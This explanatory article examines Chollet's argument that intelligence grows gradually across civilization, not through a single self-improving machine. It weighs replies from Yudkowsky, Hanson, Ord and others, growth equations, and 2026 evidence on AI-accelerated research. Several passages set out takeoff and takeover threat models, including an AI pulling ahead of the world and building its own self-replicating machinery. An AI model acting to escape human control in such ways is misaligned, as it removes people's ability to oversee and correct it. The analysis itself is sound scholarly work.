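# François Chollet's alternative to an intelligence explosion: gradual growth of intelligence across civilization

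## What Chollet proposed in place of an intelligence explosion

François Chollet's alternative to an intelligence explosion is that human civilization as a whole, rather than any single machine, improves its own intelligence. It has done so for thousands of years through language, writing, science and computers. Chollet argued that advanced AI would add to this process as earlier tools did, and that people would use it to build better AI while progress continued at a roughly constant pace. He made the case in a November 2017 essay, and people who expected much more abrupt progress soon replied.

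The idea Chollet opposed goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human being. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better machine than people can. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later machines, so the first would be "the last invention that man need ever make". Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that Good left one step implicit: each better machine must go on to design a still better one. This process, in which a system's gains in ability produce its next gains, is usually called recursive self-improvement.

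Chollet criticized a more specific scenario, the "seed AI". Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, coined the term in 1998. As Chollet describes it, someone builds a first AI slightly better than humans at solving problems in general. It starts designing better AIs, and soon these are orders of magnitude beyond us. In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky accepted this as more or less what he had meant, though he now preferred to talk about "capability gain", the general question of how a system's power grows with more resources and optimization.

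Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff lasts days to months, usually with one system in the lead and little large-scale economic change beforehand. The seed AI story is the standard example. Belief in a fast takeoff is still widespread among AI researchers, entrepreneurs and safety specialists, according to the editor's introduction to Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*.

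Chollet is a software engineer and AI researcher who worked at Google for some years and created Keras, a popular software library for building neural networks. He later devised the ARC-AGI tests, which measure how well an AI system solves unfamiliar puzzles, and co-founded the ARC Prize and the AI lab Ndea.

Readers in 2017 were responding to an essay titled "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", which Chollet's website now lists as "The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion". The milder title fits the argument better, because Chollet drew conclusions about machines that did not yet exist from observations about people, institutions and feedback loops, and this does not prove that an explosion is impossible. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, writing as Boaz (2017) in *on the impossiblity of intelligence explosion*, agreed with parts of the essay but "not with the title".

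### The argument of the essay

Chollet's argument starts from the claim that intelligence emerges from a brain, a body and an environment together. He objected to the picture of a "brain in jar" that an engineer could make as intelligent as desired, whatever its situation. In a later interview, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *François Chollet*, he compared this mistake to treating intelligence like the height of a building, which can be measured in isolation.

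In the essay's best-known illustration, Chollet imagined a newborn human brain in an octopus's body at the bottom of the sea. He doubted that it would learn to use the eight limbs or survive more than a few days, because a human brain has built-in expectations of hands that grab, a mouth that sucks and eyes on a moving head. He argued that intelligence also depends on culture, writing that children who grow up in the wild do not develop human intelligence and cannot pick up language later. In his view, mind, body and environment have to develop together, and improving a brain alone would be like speeding up the conveyor belt in a factory and expecting more goods at the end of the line.

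He also appealed to the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method beats random chance across all possible problems, and concluded that "general" intelligence does not exist. The theorem is weak support for that conclusion because it gives every conceivable world equal weight, and the actual world, as Yudkowsky replied, is unusually orderly. But most of the essay does not depend on the theorem.

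Chollet next argued that the environment, not the brain, is currently the bottleneck on what clever people achieve. A bottleneck is the slowest necessary part of a process, and it limits the whole however much the other parts improve. People with exceptional IQs mostly lead ordinary lives, whereas if brains were the limit, he reasoned, they would be taking over the world and solving problems that everyone else had thought unsolvable. A gifted person 10,000 years ago would have spoken one language of fewer than 5,000 words and never learned to read. Chollet said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that even Einstein needed to meet a great problem at the right moment, and might otherwise have remained a patent clerk.

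Chollet's idea of externalized intelligence is that human problem-solving ability comes mostly from outside the brain. A person who takes notes or writes a program is moving thought out of their head, and over generations books, mathematics, computers and institutions have together come to hold far more of it than any brain does. A scientist who makes a breakthrough relies on colleagues, instruments, notation and centuries of earlier results. Chollet suggested that the scientist's own thinking may matter little more than "the work of a single transistor on a chip", in a passage quoted in Crivello's blog post *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, which disputes much of Chollet's essay.

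Chollet concluded that civilization is the real problem-solver. None of the billions of human brains has designed an intelligence greater than itself, but he thought civilization may well do so. He wrote that "it is civilization as a whole that will create superhuman AI", over a very long time and with the help of countless people. When he considered whether a superhuman AI could develop an AI greater than itself, he answered, "No, no more than any of us can." The comparison assumes that one advanced AI has roughly the same relation to civilization as one person does, and his critics attacked this assumption.

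Chollet expected future AIs to "contribute to our civilization", which would use them to extend the abilities of the next ones. He accepted recursive self-improvement, but thought it had been going on for ages, since people design AI with tools they are always improving. He did not expect better artificial brains to change the process fundamentally.

Chollet pointed out that such self-reinforcing systems are common. Better manufacturing robots make better manufacturing robots, a larger empire has greater means to expand, and an investor with more money can make more. He argued that these systems do not usually explode because each is part of something larger, and when one part improves, another becomes the bottleneck. Growth also provokes resistance, as when an empire expands and its neighbours ally against it. A system with smarter parts also has more trouble coordinating them.

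Chollet's main example was science. He had argued since a 2012 essay that science consumes exponentially growing resources but makes only linear progress, even though the technology it produces gives scientists better computers and instruments, which should speed up their work. He therefore expected civilization's intelligence to keep growing in the age of AI, but at "a roughly linear pace".

### Locus, continuity and pace

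Chollet's argument combines three claims, each of which could be true or false independently of the others. The first is that civilization improves itself, and no individual machine can do this alone. The second is that AI joins this process without changing its nature. The third is that progress is linear.

Some of the essay's first readers accepted one part of it and rejected another. Barak also described progress as people continually using their tools and understanding to build better tools, which is close to Chollet's view of where improvement happens and of its continuity. But he thought this was why science has been accelerating. Crivello loved the idea of civilization as an outer layer of the brain, but held that a few individuals push it forward and that its growth is already exponential. The opposite combination is also possible. A single AI could redesign itself without outside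 help, but each round of improvement could be harder than the last, until the gains dwindled to nothing. Ord counts such a case as recursive self-improvement. It would refute Chollet's claim about where improvement happens, but it would not produce an explosion.

Continuity is the hardest of the three to pin down, because every technology resembles earlier ones in some respects. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that feedback loops are not new, since better chips already run better tools for designing chips. But they think AI differs in how much of the research it could do. Chip-design tools leave most of the research to people, whereas AI systems could take over a growing share of it, so that each advance in software speeds up a larger part of the process that produces the next one. They estimate that at full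 automation, even today's rate of efficiency improvement would enlarge the automated research workforce a hundredfold over months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. If they are right, AI could begin as one more research tool and still end up changing the process of research.

Chollet's recent language is in slight tension with his older view. Y Combinator's profile of his laboratory, *Ndea*, describes a "knowledge and technology colossus" that humanity built together over ten thousand generations, which is almost the same picture of civilization he gave in 2017. But the profile also promises "a factory for rapid scientific advancement". In January 2025, according to The Decoder's *Ndea's deep learning-guided program synthesis aims to create AI that learns*, Chollet described the goal as AI that learns at least as efficiently as people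 and keeps improving "with no bottlenecks in sight". These statements promote a new company and don't retract his earlier view. He may also have meant only that the learning method would face no bottlenecks, which is compatible with bottlenecks everywhere else. Still, he would have little reason to build such a factory if he thought better artificial brains could make no difference to the pace of science.

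### What "linear" means

The claim about pace is the only one of the three with a mathematical form. Ord sets out the possibilities with a single equation:

dA/dt = kAʳ

Here A is some measure of capability, dA/dt is the rate at which it grows, and k is a constant. The exponent r determines how much existing capability helps produce more. If r is 0, existing capability does not help, and capability grows by the same amount each period, which is linear growth. If r is 1, it grows by the same percentage each period, which is exponential growth. If r is greater than 1, the percentage itself rises as capability grows, which is hyperbolic growth. If r is between 0 and 1, growth is faster than linear but slower than exponential.

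These cases have very different doubling times, even when the quantity starts at 100 and at first grows by about 3 a year in each.

| Growth | Rule | 100 to 200 | 200 to 400 | 400 to 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Gains 3 each year | 33 years | 67 years | 133 years |
| Exponential | Gains 3% each year | 23 years | 23 years | 23 years |
| Hyperbolic | Growth rate starts at 3% and doubles whenever the quantity doubles | 17 years | 8 years | 4 years |

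The time per hyperbolic doubling shrinks so quickly that any number of doublings fit into about the first 33 years. The hyperbolic formula has gone to infinity by the time the linear quantity has doubled once. Ord retells a 1985 example from Ray Solomonoff, an early AI theorist. If AI systems did all the work of doubling computing speeds, each doubling would also make them work twice as fast. If the first doubling took two years, the next would take one year and the one after that six months. The speed would be infinite after four years.

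Ord doubts that anyone in the field literally expects growth to reach infinity in finite time. Some limit that the equation leaves out must take effect first. New models take time to train, and new chips take time to manufacture. Ord shows that if each round of the loop has a minimum duration, growth can't reach infinity in finite time, though it can still be faster than any exponential if each round adds enough.

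The bottlenecks Chollet describes can end an explosion, or limit its speed, without making the growth before that point linear. Chollet allowed that self-improving systems may follow a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that climbs steeply and then levels off. The early part of such a curve can look exponential, and its shape does not determine how high the plateau will be. If AI levelled off at a thousand times human ability, the curve would be sigmoid, but the seed AI story would still have been largely correct.

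Whether growth is linear also depends on the unit of measurement. Computer performance, for example, grows exponentially when measured in operations per second but linearly when measured in doublings. Intelligence has no agreed unit, and Ord finds it "remarkably unclear" what A should stand for.

### What a denial of fast takeoff requires

Chollet could give up linear growth and still reject a fast takeoff. A civilization whose abilities grew by 3% a year would take more than 23 years to double them, which is too slow to call an explosion. He needs only the weaker claims that no single system gets far ahead of the rest of the world and that progress in the world as a whole does not suddenly speed up.

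Chollet's claim about where intelligence improves supports the idea that growth is spread across civilization, but not that it is gradual. Civilization might improve itself collectively and still go from doubling in decades to doubling in months. The economist Robin Hanson separates local growth, in which one project outgrows everyone else, from global growth, in which the whole economy speeds up together. Chollet's points about octopuses and externalized intelligence are mainly arguments against local growth.

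Whether continuity with the past rules out a global intelligence explosion depends on how civilization has grown so far. If growth has been linear or exponential, continuing the pattern would be slow. If it has been hyperbolic, each doubling would take less time than the last, and an explosion could arrive without any break in the pattern. Chollet therefore needs some claim about pace, but a much weaker one than he made, because growth could be much faster than linear without being as abrupt as a seed AI. In what Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, calls a slow takeoff, world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within one year. That is gradual compared with a seed AI but extremely fast compared with linear growth.

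His flat "no" to the question of whether a superhuman AI could develop a greater one is also a stronger claim than he needs. He only needs to show that the AI could not do it quickly or without the rest of the world.

The meaning of "intelligence explosion" has also shifted since 2017. Chan and colleagues define it as a dramatic acceleration, driven by AI, that compresses years of advances into months or less. Their definition doesn't require a lone machine, and they have in mind large numbers of AI systems working as researchers inside a company, with access to its computers, code and records. These systems can already draw on a good deal of externalized intelligence, so the "brain in jar" objection is weaker against them than against a seed AI. Chollet could answer that the company still depends on everyone else for chips, electricity and problems worth solving.

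## Whether civilization or a single machine does the improving

Two premises support Chollet's view that civilization, rather than any single machine, improves intelligence. The first is that no individual mind gets further than civilization does. The second is that brains were never the bottleneck in designing AI, so better artificial brains would not change the process. Yudkowsky argued against both in 2017, and the record of AI since then is relevant to both.

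### Can one mind get further than civilization?

In his MIRI reply, Yudkowsky restated Chollet's premise in general form as the claim that no single agent can get much further on a problem than a civilization that has worked hard on it. He thought the chess computer Deep Blue had already refuted this, and that Go refuted it more dramatically. Human skill at Go comes from a long tradition of recorded games and of masters who train their successors. Yudkowsky doubted that even the most talented person, reinventing the game alone, could beat a low-ranking professional. Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo started from a store of human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with only the rules and far surpassed the best human players after three days of playing against itself.

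So at Go, a lone learner did not need externalized intelligence. Whether the same could happen in research depends on how much research resembles Go, and the two differ greatly in how easily results can be tested. The rules of Go are a perfect simulator because they fix every legal move and determine who has won, so a program can play as many games as its computers allow and get the correct result of each. A scientist testing a drug has to wait to see whether patients recover. Hanson said in a 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, that people with long experience in AI can list the simplifying assumptions that made AlphaGo's problem easier than most.

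Yudkowsky anticipated this objection and denied that a sharp line separates Go from general problem-solving. He used coin flips to explain why. A program that always gives heads a 73% chance does well with only one kind of coin. Laplace's rule of succession gradually learns the bias of any coin, because after M heads and N tails it gives heads a chance of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) on the next flip. But it can't detect that heads and tails are alternating, which a person soon sees. Each of these learners copes with a wider range of worlds than the one before. Yudkowsky saw no break on this scale between AlphaGo Zero and a human, and therefore no strong reason why a more general system couldn't overtake people at science too.

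The coin example is a good argument that generality comes in degrees, but it shows little about how much experience more general learners need or how quickly the world can provide it. Yudkowsky replied that needing some experience doesn't mean needing a lot, and that an AI might need three days of it where Chollet imagines decades. This is logically correct, but how much experience an AI needs still has to be determined separately for each field.

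Mathematics is now the hardest case for Chollet's view. In 2026 an AI model disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old problem about when one can reverse a map built from polynomials. Mathematicians, with all their books, journals and computers, had struggled for decades without settling it. The economics writer Noah Smith reports in his newsletter Noahpinion that Terence Tao, whom he calls the greatest living mathematician, used AI to help him understand the solution. Smith adds that AI solved an important open question in quantum cryptography around the same time.

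Chollet's best answer is that these systems learned their mathematics from civilization's writings, so civilization deserves the credit for their successes. He is partly right, since the systems would not exist without those papers and textbooks, but every human mathematician learned from them too. If that is enough to credit civilization, no machine's achievement could count against Chollet's claim, and the claim has no bearing on takeoff. Takeoff depends on how far a system can go after learning from those writings, and in mathematics it can go further than everyone before it.

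However, mathematics has the same advantage as Go, since one can check a proof without running an experiment. Smith quotes Clifford Sosin, who argues that a smarter reasoner fills in the gaps between known facts but "doesn't produce new facts". AI research lies between mathematics and medicine. A computer can check code and score a model on a test, but testing a new training method requires training a model with it, which takes time and expensive chips. AlphaGo Zero also didn't design its successor. Chollet could concede Go and mathematics and still hold that building better AI takes a civilization.

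Yudkowsky also cites a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, beat thousands of people who coordinated in an online forum under the guidance of four chess masters. Yudkowsky took this as evidence that human brains combine poorly, because they can exchange thoughts only through the narrow channel of speech. If so, a machine wouldn't need the brainpower of a thousand people to beat a thousand people. But a chess game is unusually hard to divide among people, since everyone has to agree on each move. Civilization gets most of its power from dividing work among people who know different things, and no individual, however gifted, could make a modern computer chip from scratch.

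Yudkowsky also thought that Chollet's argument, if it worked, would show that humans can't be much more capable than chimpanzees. Chimpanzees are also part of a larger system that limits them, and even the cleverest don't build rockets. He gave a biological reason not to infer the limits of intelligence from people like Einstein. Suppose a mental ability needed ten separate genetic parts, each present in half the population. Only about one person in a thousand would have all ten, too few for natural selection to favour the combination. Complex abilities therefore have to be nearly universal in a species, and geniuses differ only slightly from other people. A machine with a brain a hundred times larger, or one running a million times faster, would differ from Einstein far more than Einstein did from other people.

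This is a strong reply to Chollet's remark that people with very high IQs don't take over the world, but it is less decisive about the gap between humans and chimpanzees. In *The intelligence explosion revisited*, Jebari and Lundborg (2018) distinguish an individual's cognitive capacity from "techne", a broader ability to solve problems that includes the use of tools, and note that human intelligence has not changed much. People 10,000 years ago had roughly our brains but could not travel to the Moon. Most of the difference between them and us is what Chollet calls externalized intelligence. However, a chimpanzee could not learn anything from a library. A modest difference in brains first gave our ancestors access to culture, and a further difference, such as the ability to copy a trained mind, might open up something comparable.

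### Were brains ever the bottleneck?

Chollet wrote that our brains "were never a significant bottleneck in the AI-design process". Yudkowsky found this startling and imagined AI researchers running 1,000 times faster inside a simulated world, with access to computers but unable to do new experiments in physics or biology. Computers would seem 1,000 times slower to them, so they would have to run smaller tests. He guessed that their progress might speed up only 50 times instead of 1,000, but thought it would clearly speed up. By contrast, he thought computers 1,000 times faster would speed up today's research by at most five times.

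A simple formula gives a similar answer for the faster researchers. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45

If labour rises 1,000-fold and computing power stays fixed, progress becomes about 45 times faster, close to Yudkowsky's guess. The formula gives hardware more weight than he did, since raising computing power alone 1,000-fold makes progress 22 times faster. It also assumes that more labour always helps, however scarce computers are, which Chollet would reject. If some experiments have to run for a month, even infinitely fast researchers would have to wait a month.

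METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides some evidence from inside an AI company. Staff at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier pace (summarized in Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). They tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

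The estimate is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that progress on Anthropic's internal index of test scores has been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. Much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, where AI does best. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the case for crediting AI with the speedup.

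Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if the twofold figure is right, the researchers themselves must have sped up by much more. Cotra reasons that because progress also comes from bigger training runs, doubling the total requires algorithms to improve two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes computing power as well as labour, and if the two matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the requirement to perhaps ten times. Cotra compares this to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside.

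That is a real but much smaller version of Yudkowsky's thought experiment. If a tenfold speed-up of researchers doubles progress, and each further tenfold speed-up doubles it again, researchers 1,000 times faster would make progress eight times as fast, rather than 50 times. The comparison is rough, because Cotra used an assumed formula to infer the tenfold speed-up from the doubling of progress, and that doubling includes growth in training runs, which faster thinking doesn't affect. But on these figures both sides are partly right, because human labour was a significant bottleneck in AI research, and once it was relieved, other bottlenecks prevented most of the gain.

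Tadepalli's estimate gives Chollet further support. A company whose researchers suddenly have more ideas will buy more computing power to test them, and after allowing for this, Tadepalli attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI. But on his account, much of the extra computing power was worth buying because AI had made the researchers faster, so the computing power isn't an entirely separate cause.

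Google's evidence is mixed. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report from October, found that "there is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI was automating some parts of the work with humans still involved. In late November, the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article describes this as AI systems helping scientists design, train and debug successor systems. The two statements may be compatible, since AI could help in these ways without measurably speeding up the whole process. The October finding deserves more weight as evidence about pace, because Kavukcuoglu's remark includes no measure of it.

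The process Kavukcuoglu described is also very close to one that Chollet said had been going on for ages, in which people use their latest tools to make better ones. Yudkowsky didn't dispute that such loops are common, but he rejected the inference that the next one will behave like the others. He pointed out that thermonuclear weapons and supernovas both fuse light elements, but experience with the weapons wouldn't help anyone survive a supernova.

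The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan offers a better argument for continuity. In a note posted in September 2026 under the name aisnakeoil, he argued that people were confusing the automation of tasks with faster progress, and faster progress with an intelligence explosion. Many software teams already had AI writing nearly all their code and released new versions somewhat faster, but it was unclear whether the software had become much better for its users. Narayanan expects AI to take over anything that people understand well enough to specify as a task. He expects humans to keep the "interstitial tasks", the essential but hard-to-define work in between, which will remain a bottleneck.

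How much a bottleneck limits progress depends on its share of the work. If AI did nine tenths of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the work would go at most ten times faster. If people's share shrank to a hundredth, the limit would be a hundred times faster. Narayanan's argument therefore depends on the interstitial work staying substantial as AI improves, and evidence from software engineering up to 2026 can't settle whether it will. He also thinks the human bottleneck is good because it keeps people in control, and he proposes regulating any process in which AI improves itself without them. A limit that needs regulation to protect it is much less secure than the one Chollet described in 2017, which was supposed to follow from how self-improving systems work.

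### Intelligence as a ratio with a limit

In March 2026 Chollet gave a different reason to expect little from better brains. In posts that Noahpinion quotes, he called intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". On this view a mind converts experience into skill, and there is a limit to how efficiently it can do so. Raising intelligence is more like making a ball rounder than making a tower taller, because once the ball is nearly a perfect sphere, little improvement is left. Chollet thought clever people were not quite at the limit yet. He granted that machines would also have greater speed, unlimited working memory and perfect recall, but said that people could get most of these advantages from external tools.

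Even if the ceiling exists and people are near it, a limit on efficiency doesn't limit total output, since two perfectly efficient engines do twice as much work as one. The tools Chollet has in mind also don't give people every advantage that machines have. A notebook extends memory and a calculator speeds up arithmetic, but neither makes its owner think ten times faster about what to write down or calculate. Yudkowsky made much the same objection in 2017, when he asked why an AI with a fast, continuous connection to its own tools should progress as slowly as people do with theirs.

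Smith is more sympathetic to Chollet than Yudkowsky is. A year earlier, he had suggested that humans might be near the maximum in some kinds of thinking, and he observes that daily life has changed remarkably little since AI became so capable. But he thinks AI could transform the economy even if it never gets much smarter than a person. The simplest reason is that AI can be copied. The birth rate fixes the supply of human minds, but anyone who builds more data centres can run more AI. Copies may be less useful than the same number of different people because, as aisnakeoil warns, researchers who all use similar models come to have similar ideas. But a large supply of cheap, competent labour would still matter.

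Smith's other main reason contradicts Chollet's faith in tools and teamwork. He suggests that nature and society have some real regularities, which he calls "cloud laws", that are too complicated for anyone to hold in mind or explain to a colleague. Linguists searched for decades for simple laws of conversation with little success, and then language models learned to converse without anyone knowing how they do it. People can't overcome this limit by cooperating, because each of them has to grasp a pattern before passing it on. If economics or the physics of turbulence has cloud laws too, AI might open up areas of science that no human group could enter.

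So far language is the only firm example, and the models learned it from text that billions of people wrote, which contained regularities no person had been able to extract. Smith's point therefore weakens Chollet's claim of continuity more than his claim about where improvement happens. In the future Smith describes, many firms run many machines, and AI makes the whole economy more productive without any single system taking over.

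### Hanson's case against a local explosion

Hanson reached Chollet's conclusion about single machines earlier, with a different argument. He made it on his blog, Overcoming Bias, in a review of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. He defined a local explosion as one in which a single project with a tiny fraction of the world's resources builds a machine that, within weeks or so, goes from usually losing to one person with ordinary tools to being able to take over the world. He accepted that smarter machines might greatly speed up the growth of the economy as a whole, but he couldn't see how one small project could out-innovate everyone else combined. If better software makes it easier to write better software, that helps the project's competitors nearly as much. The project could keep its discoveries secret, but it would then lose the revenue it needed to grow.

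Hanson bases most of his case on how innovation happens. He argued that a capable mind contains thousands of specialized parts, and that improving it means improving a great many of them. In his nine years as an AI researcher, he had never seen one reasonable overall design do hugely better than another, and getting many details right mattered more. He told AI Impacts that most innovation comes from many small advances, and that even big ideas usually need a lot of small ones to make them work. The speed of the best locomotives, for example, rose fairly smoothly from about 1800. Hanson compared belief in a local explosion to someone in the year 1000 hearing that "industry" is coming and picturing a blacksmith who forges it alone and waves it about in the town square.

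Hanson also had an explanation of why humans came to dominate other primates, the precedent that Yudkowsky relies on. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, reproduces a passage with fifteen arguments against a local explosion, several of them about this precedent. In Hanson's view, human brains differ only modestly from those of other primates, but the difference was enough for people to learn from each other, and innovations then accumulated through culture. On this account, humans came to dominate by sharing what they learned, which makes them a poor model for a machine that would do so by thinking on its own.

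Recent AI fits this picture only in part. Language models do a wide range of tasks with broadly similar designs, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that developers would have to improve thousands of separate parts. Hanson also expected software to take centuries to rival human abilities. But the models' abilities come from enormous quantities of text and computing power, much as he would expect if detail and hardware matter more than a brilliant design, and several companies are building them at once.

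The MIRI reply to Chollet contains the main elements of an answer to Hanson. Yudkowsky argued that the growth of our ancestors' brains over the last few million years implies increasing returns to brain size, so small improvements in a mind can have large effects. He also thought feedback would help more inside a machine than outside it. A machine's parts can exchange information far faster than people can talk, and it can copy what it knows, whereas every human child has to learn from scratch. A sufficiently capable AI might also stop depending on the economy altogether. If it could work out which proteins fold into the shapes it needed, it could build its own biological machinery and then machines that copy themselves.

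Hanson would say that this last step assumes the lead that needs explaining, since other people's AIs would be working on proteins too. His argument depends on innovations spreading, and he assumed that a team with an improvement usually sells access to it. AI companies do sell access to their models, but they also keep some models and information private. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's observation that companies have unreleased models more powerful than the public ones. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". If a company's best AI researchers are machines that it keeps to itself, it could pull ahead of its rivals for a time. It would still be far from outgrowing the whole world, and with thousands of employees and huge data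 centres, it would be much larger than the tiny project in the original story.

Hanson therefore agrees with Chollet that improvement happens across civilization. On Overcoming Bias, he described intelligence as the ability to do mental tasks, averaged over many of them. Intelligence in this sense is general enough to compare across minds and situations, and he expects machines eventually to have more of it than people at nearly everything. But his case against a local explosion would stand even if Chollet were wrong about bodies, environments and the impossibility of general intelligence. It also allows for a civilization that collectively improves itself much faster with AI than before, which Chollet denied.

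## Why Chollet expects linear progress, and whether the record shows it

Chollet bases his claim that progress is linear mainly on the example of science, and he explained his reasons in an earlier essay, *The Singularity is not coming* (2012).

Chollet began by arguing that scientific progress had not kept pace with the resources behind it. The number of scientists doubled about every 50 years from 1500 to 1900, then grew about tenfold every 50 years in the twentieth century. Computers became a million times faster between 1960 and 2012. Yet it seemed to him that physics had advanced slightly less from 1940 to 1990 than in the previous 50 years, and he judged that knowledge in computer science was only a few times broader than in 1960. He explained this by saying that the first people in a field make the discoveries that are both important and easy, and wrote that no information theorist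 will ever surpass the 1948 paper that founded the subject.

### The 2012 model

Chollet imagined a new field with 100 possible discoveries. Each has a random impact between 0 and 100 and requires a random amount of effort between 0 and 100. Researchers arrive one after another, and each has 100 units of effort to spend on the remaining discoveries that give the most total impact. Over 100 simulations, the first researcher's total impact averaged 801, the second's 310 and the third's 246.

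He read these numbers as an exponential decline, in which impact falls by a constant factor from one researcher to the next. If so, exponentially growing resources would just offset the growing difficulty, and progress would be linear. A self-improving AI would do worse unless someone kept giving it exponentially more computing power. Its discoveries would speed up its later work, but their impact would shrink so fast that its total knowledge, and therefore the speed of its work, would approach a ceiling, and its rate of progress would fall towards zero. Chollet allowed that progress might look exponential at first if enough big discoveries were available.

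His own numbers don't fit an exponential decline. If impact had kept falling by the same factor, the third researcher would have scored about 120 instead of 246. A better fit follows from his assumptions, though the calculation is this reference's own and not Chollet's. The total impact of the first n researchers is about

816 × √n

for n up to about 16. This predicts scores of 816, 338 and 259 for the first three, close to what he found, and the tenth researcher still adds about 132.

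The square root appears because researchers start with the discoveries that offer the most impact per unit of effort. To use four times as much effort, they have to accept half as much impact per unit. Twice as many discoveries are then worth pursuing, and the average discovery takes twice as much effort but has the same impact as before. Total impact therefore doubles when effort quadruples.

This penalty is much milder than Chollet supposed. If total effort grows tenfold every 50 years, total impact still grows exponentially, by about 3.2-fold every 50 years, until the pool of discoveries runs low. A pool of 100 discoveries runs low soon, since the first 16 or so researchers account for about two thirds of all the impact and about 50 researchers exhaust the pool. With a million discoveries, the square-root law would hold for about 167,000 researchers. The size of the pool therefore determines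 how long exponential growth can last, although Chollet wrote that it changes only the scale of the graph.

Chollet recognized that real fields keep opening up new questions, as happened with the transistor. In response, he applied the same model to new paradigms, which he said also arrive at a linear rate when resources grow exponentially. That step relies on the same misreading, so it can't support the conclusion either.

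The square-root law does produce linear progress in a different case. Suppose an AI has a fixed amount of hardware and its research speed is proportional to what it knows. When its knowledge doubles, it works twice as fast, but the next unit of knowledge also takes twice as much effort. The two effects cancel, so the AI learns at a constant rate, with neither an explosion nor the stagnation Chollet concluded would follow.

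### How strong the feedback has to be

The same reasoning works for other assumptions about difficulty and feedback. Let knowledge grow as total effort to the power b, and let research speed grow as knowledge to the power c. A low b means that discoveries quickly get harder, and a high c means that knowledge greatly speeds up further research. With constant resources, growth is slower than exponential if bc is below 1, exponential if bc equals 1, and hyperbolic (an explosion) if bc is above 1. The exponent in Ord's growth equation is r = 1 + c − 1/b.

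In Chollet's model b is ½, and the result depends entirely on c:

| Research speed grows as | bc | Growth of knowledge with constant resources |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all (c = 0) | 0 | Slower than linear |
| Knowledge (c = 1) | 0.5 | Linear |
| Knowledge squared (c = 2) | 1 | Exponential |
| Knowledge cubed (c = 3) | 1.5 | Hyperbolic |

Even if discoveries get harder, that alone can't rule out an explosion, because the outcome also depends on how much each discovery speeds up research. If the speedup is below the threshold for an explosion, linear growth is only one of the possible results.

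A blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) gives another argument for nearly linear growth. If the speed of improvement depends only on the logarithm of intelligence, intelligence grows over time T like T log T, "barely more than linear". The author says we can't know for sure whether designing machines has diminishing returns like those in chess, but finds it very plausible. That is enough to undermine Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

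How long bc stays at a given level also matters. The philosopher David Thorstad gives an example in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a famous 1960 model extrapolated the trend to an infinite population in 2026. Growth slowed instead. Ord points out that without strong assumptions about how the feedback changes, measurements over a limited range can neither confirm an explosion nor rule one out.

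### Evidence from science and industry

Chollet later added a note to his 2012 post saying that a 2018 article by Stripe co-founder Patrick Collison and physicist Michael Nielsen supplied data for his hypothesis. Collison and Nielsen showed scientists pairs of Nobel-winning discoveries from their own field and asked which was more important. In physics, 93 researchers judged 1,370 pairs and rated the discoveries of the 1910s to 1930s, when quantum mechanics took shape, above most later work. In chemistry and medicine, ratings rose only slightly over the century, despite an enormous increase in the number of scientists.

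In *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, a clip from his interview with Lex Fridman, Chollet called the quantity such a study should measure the "temporal density of significance", or how much important discovery there is in each stretch of time. If science were advancing exponentially, this density should rise, either because discoveries come more often or because they matter more. The survey is reasonable evidence about whether discoveries matter more, but it can't test whether they come more often. Each Nobel field has one prize a year, so the number of winning discoveries can't grow much, however many others deserve to win.

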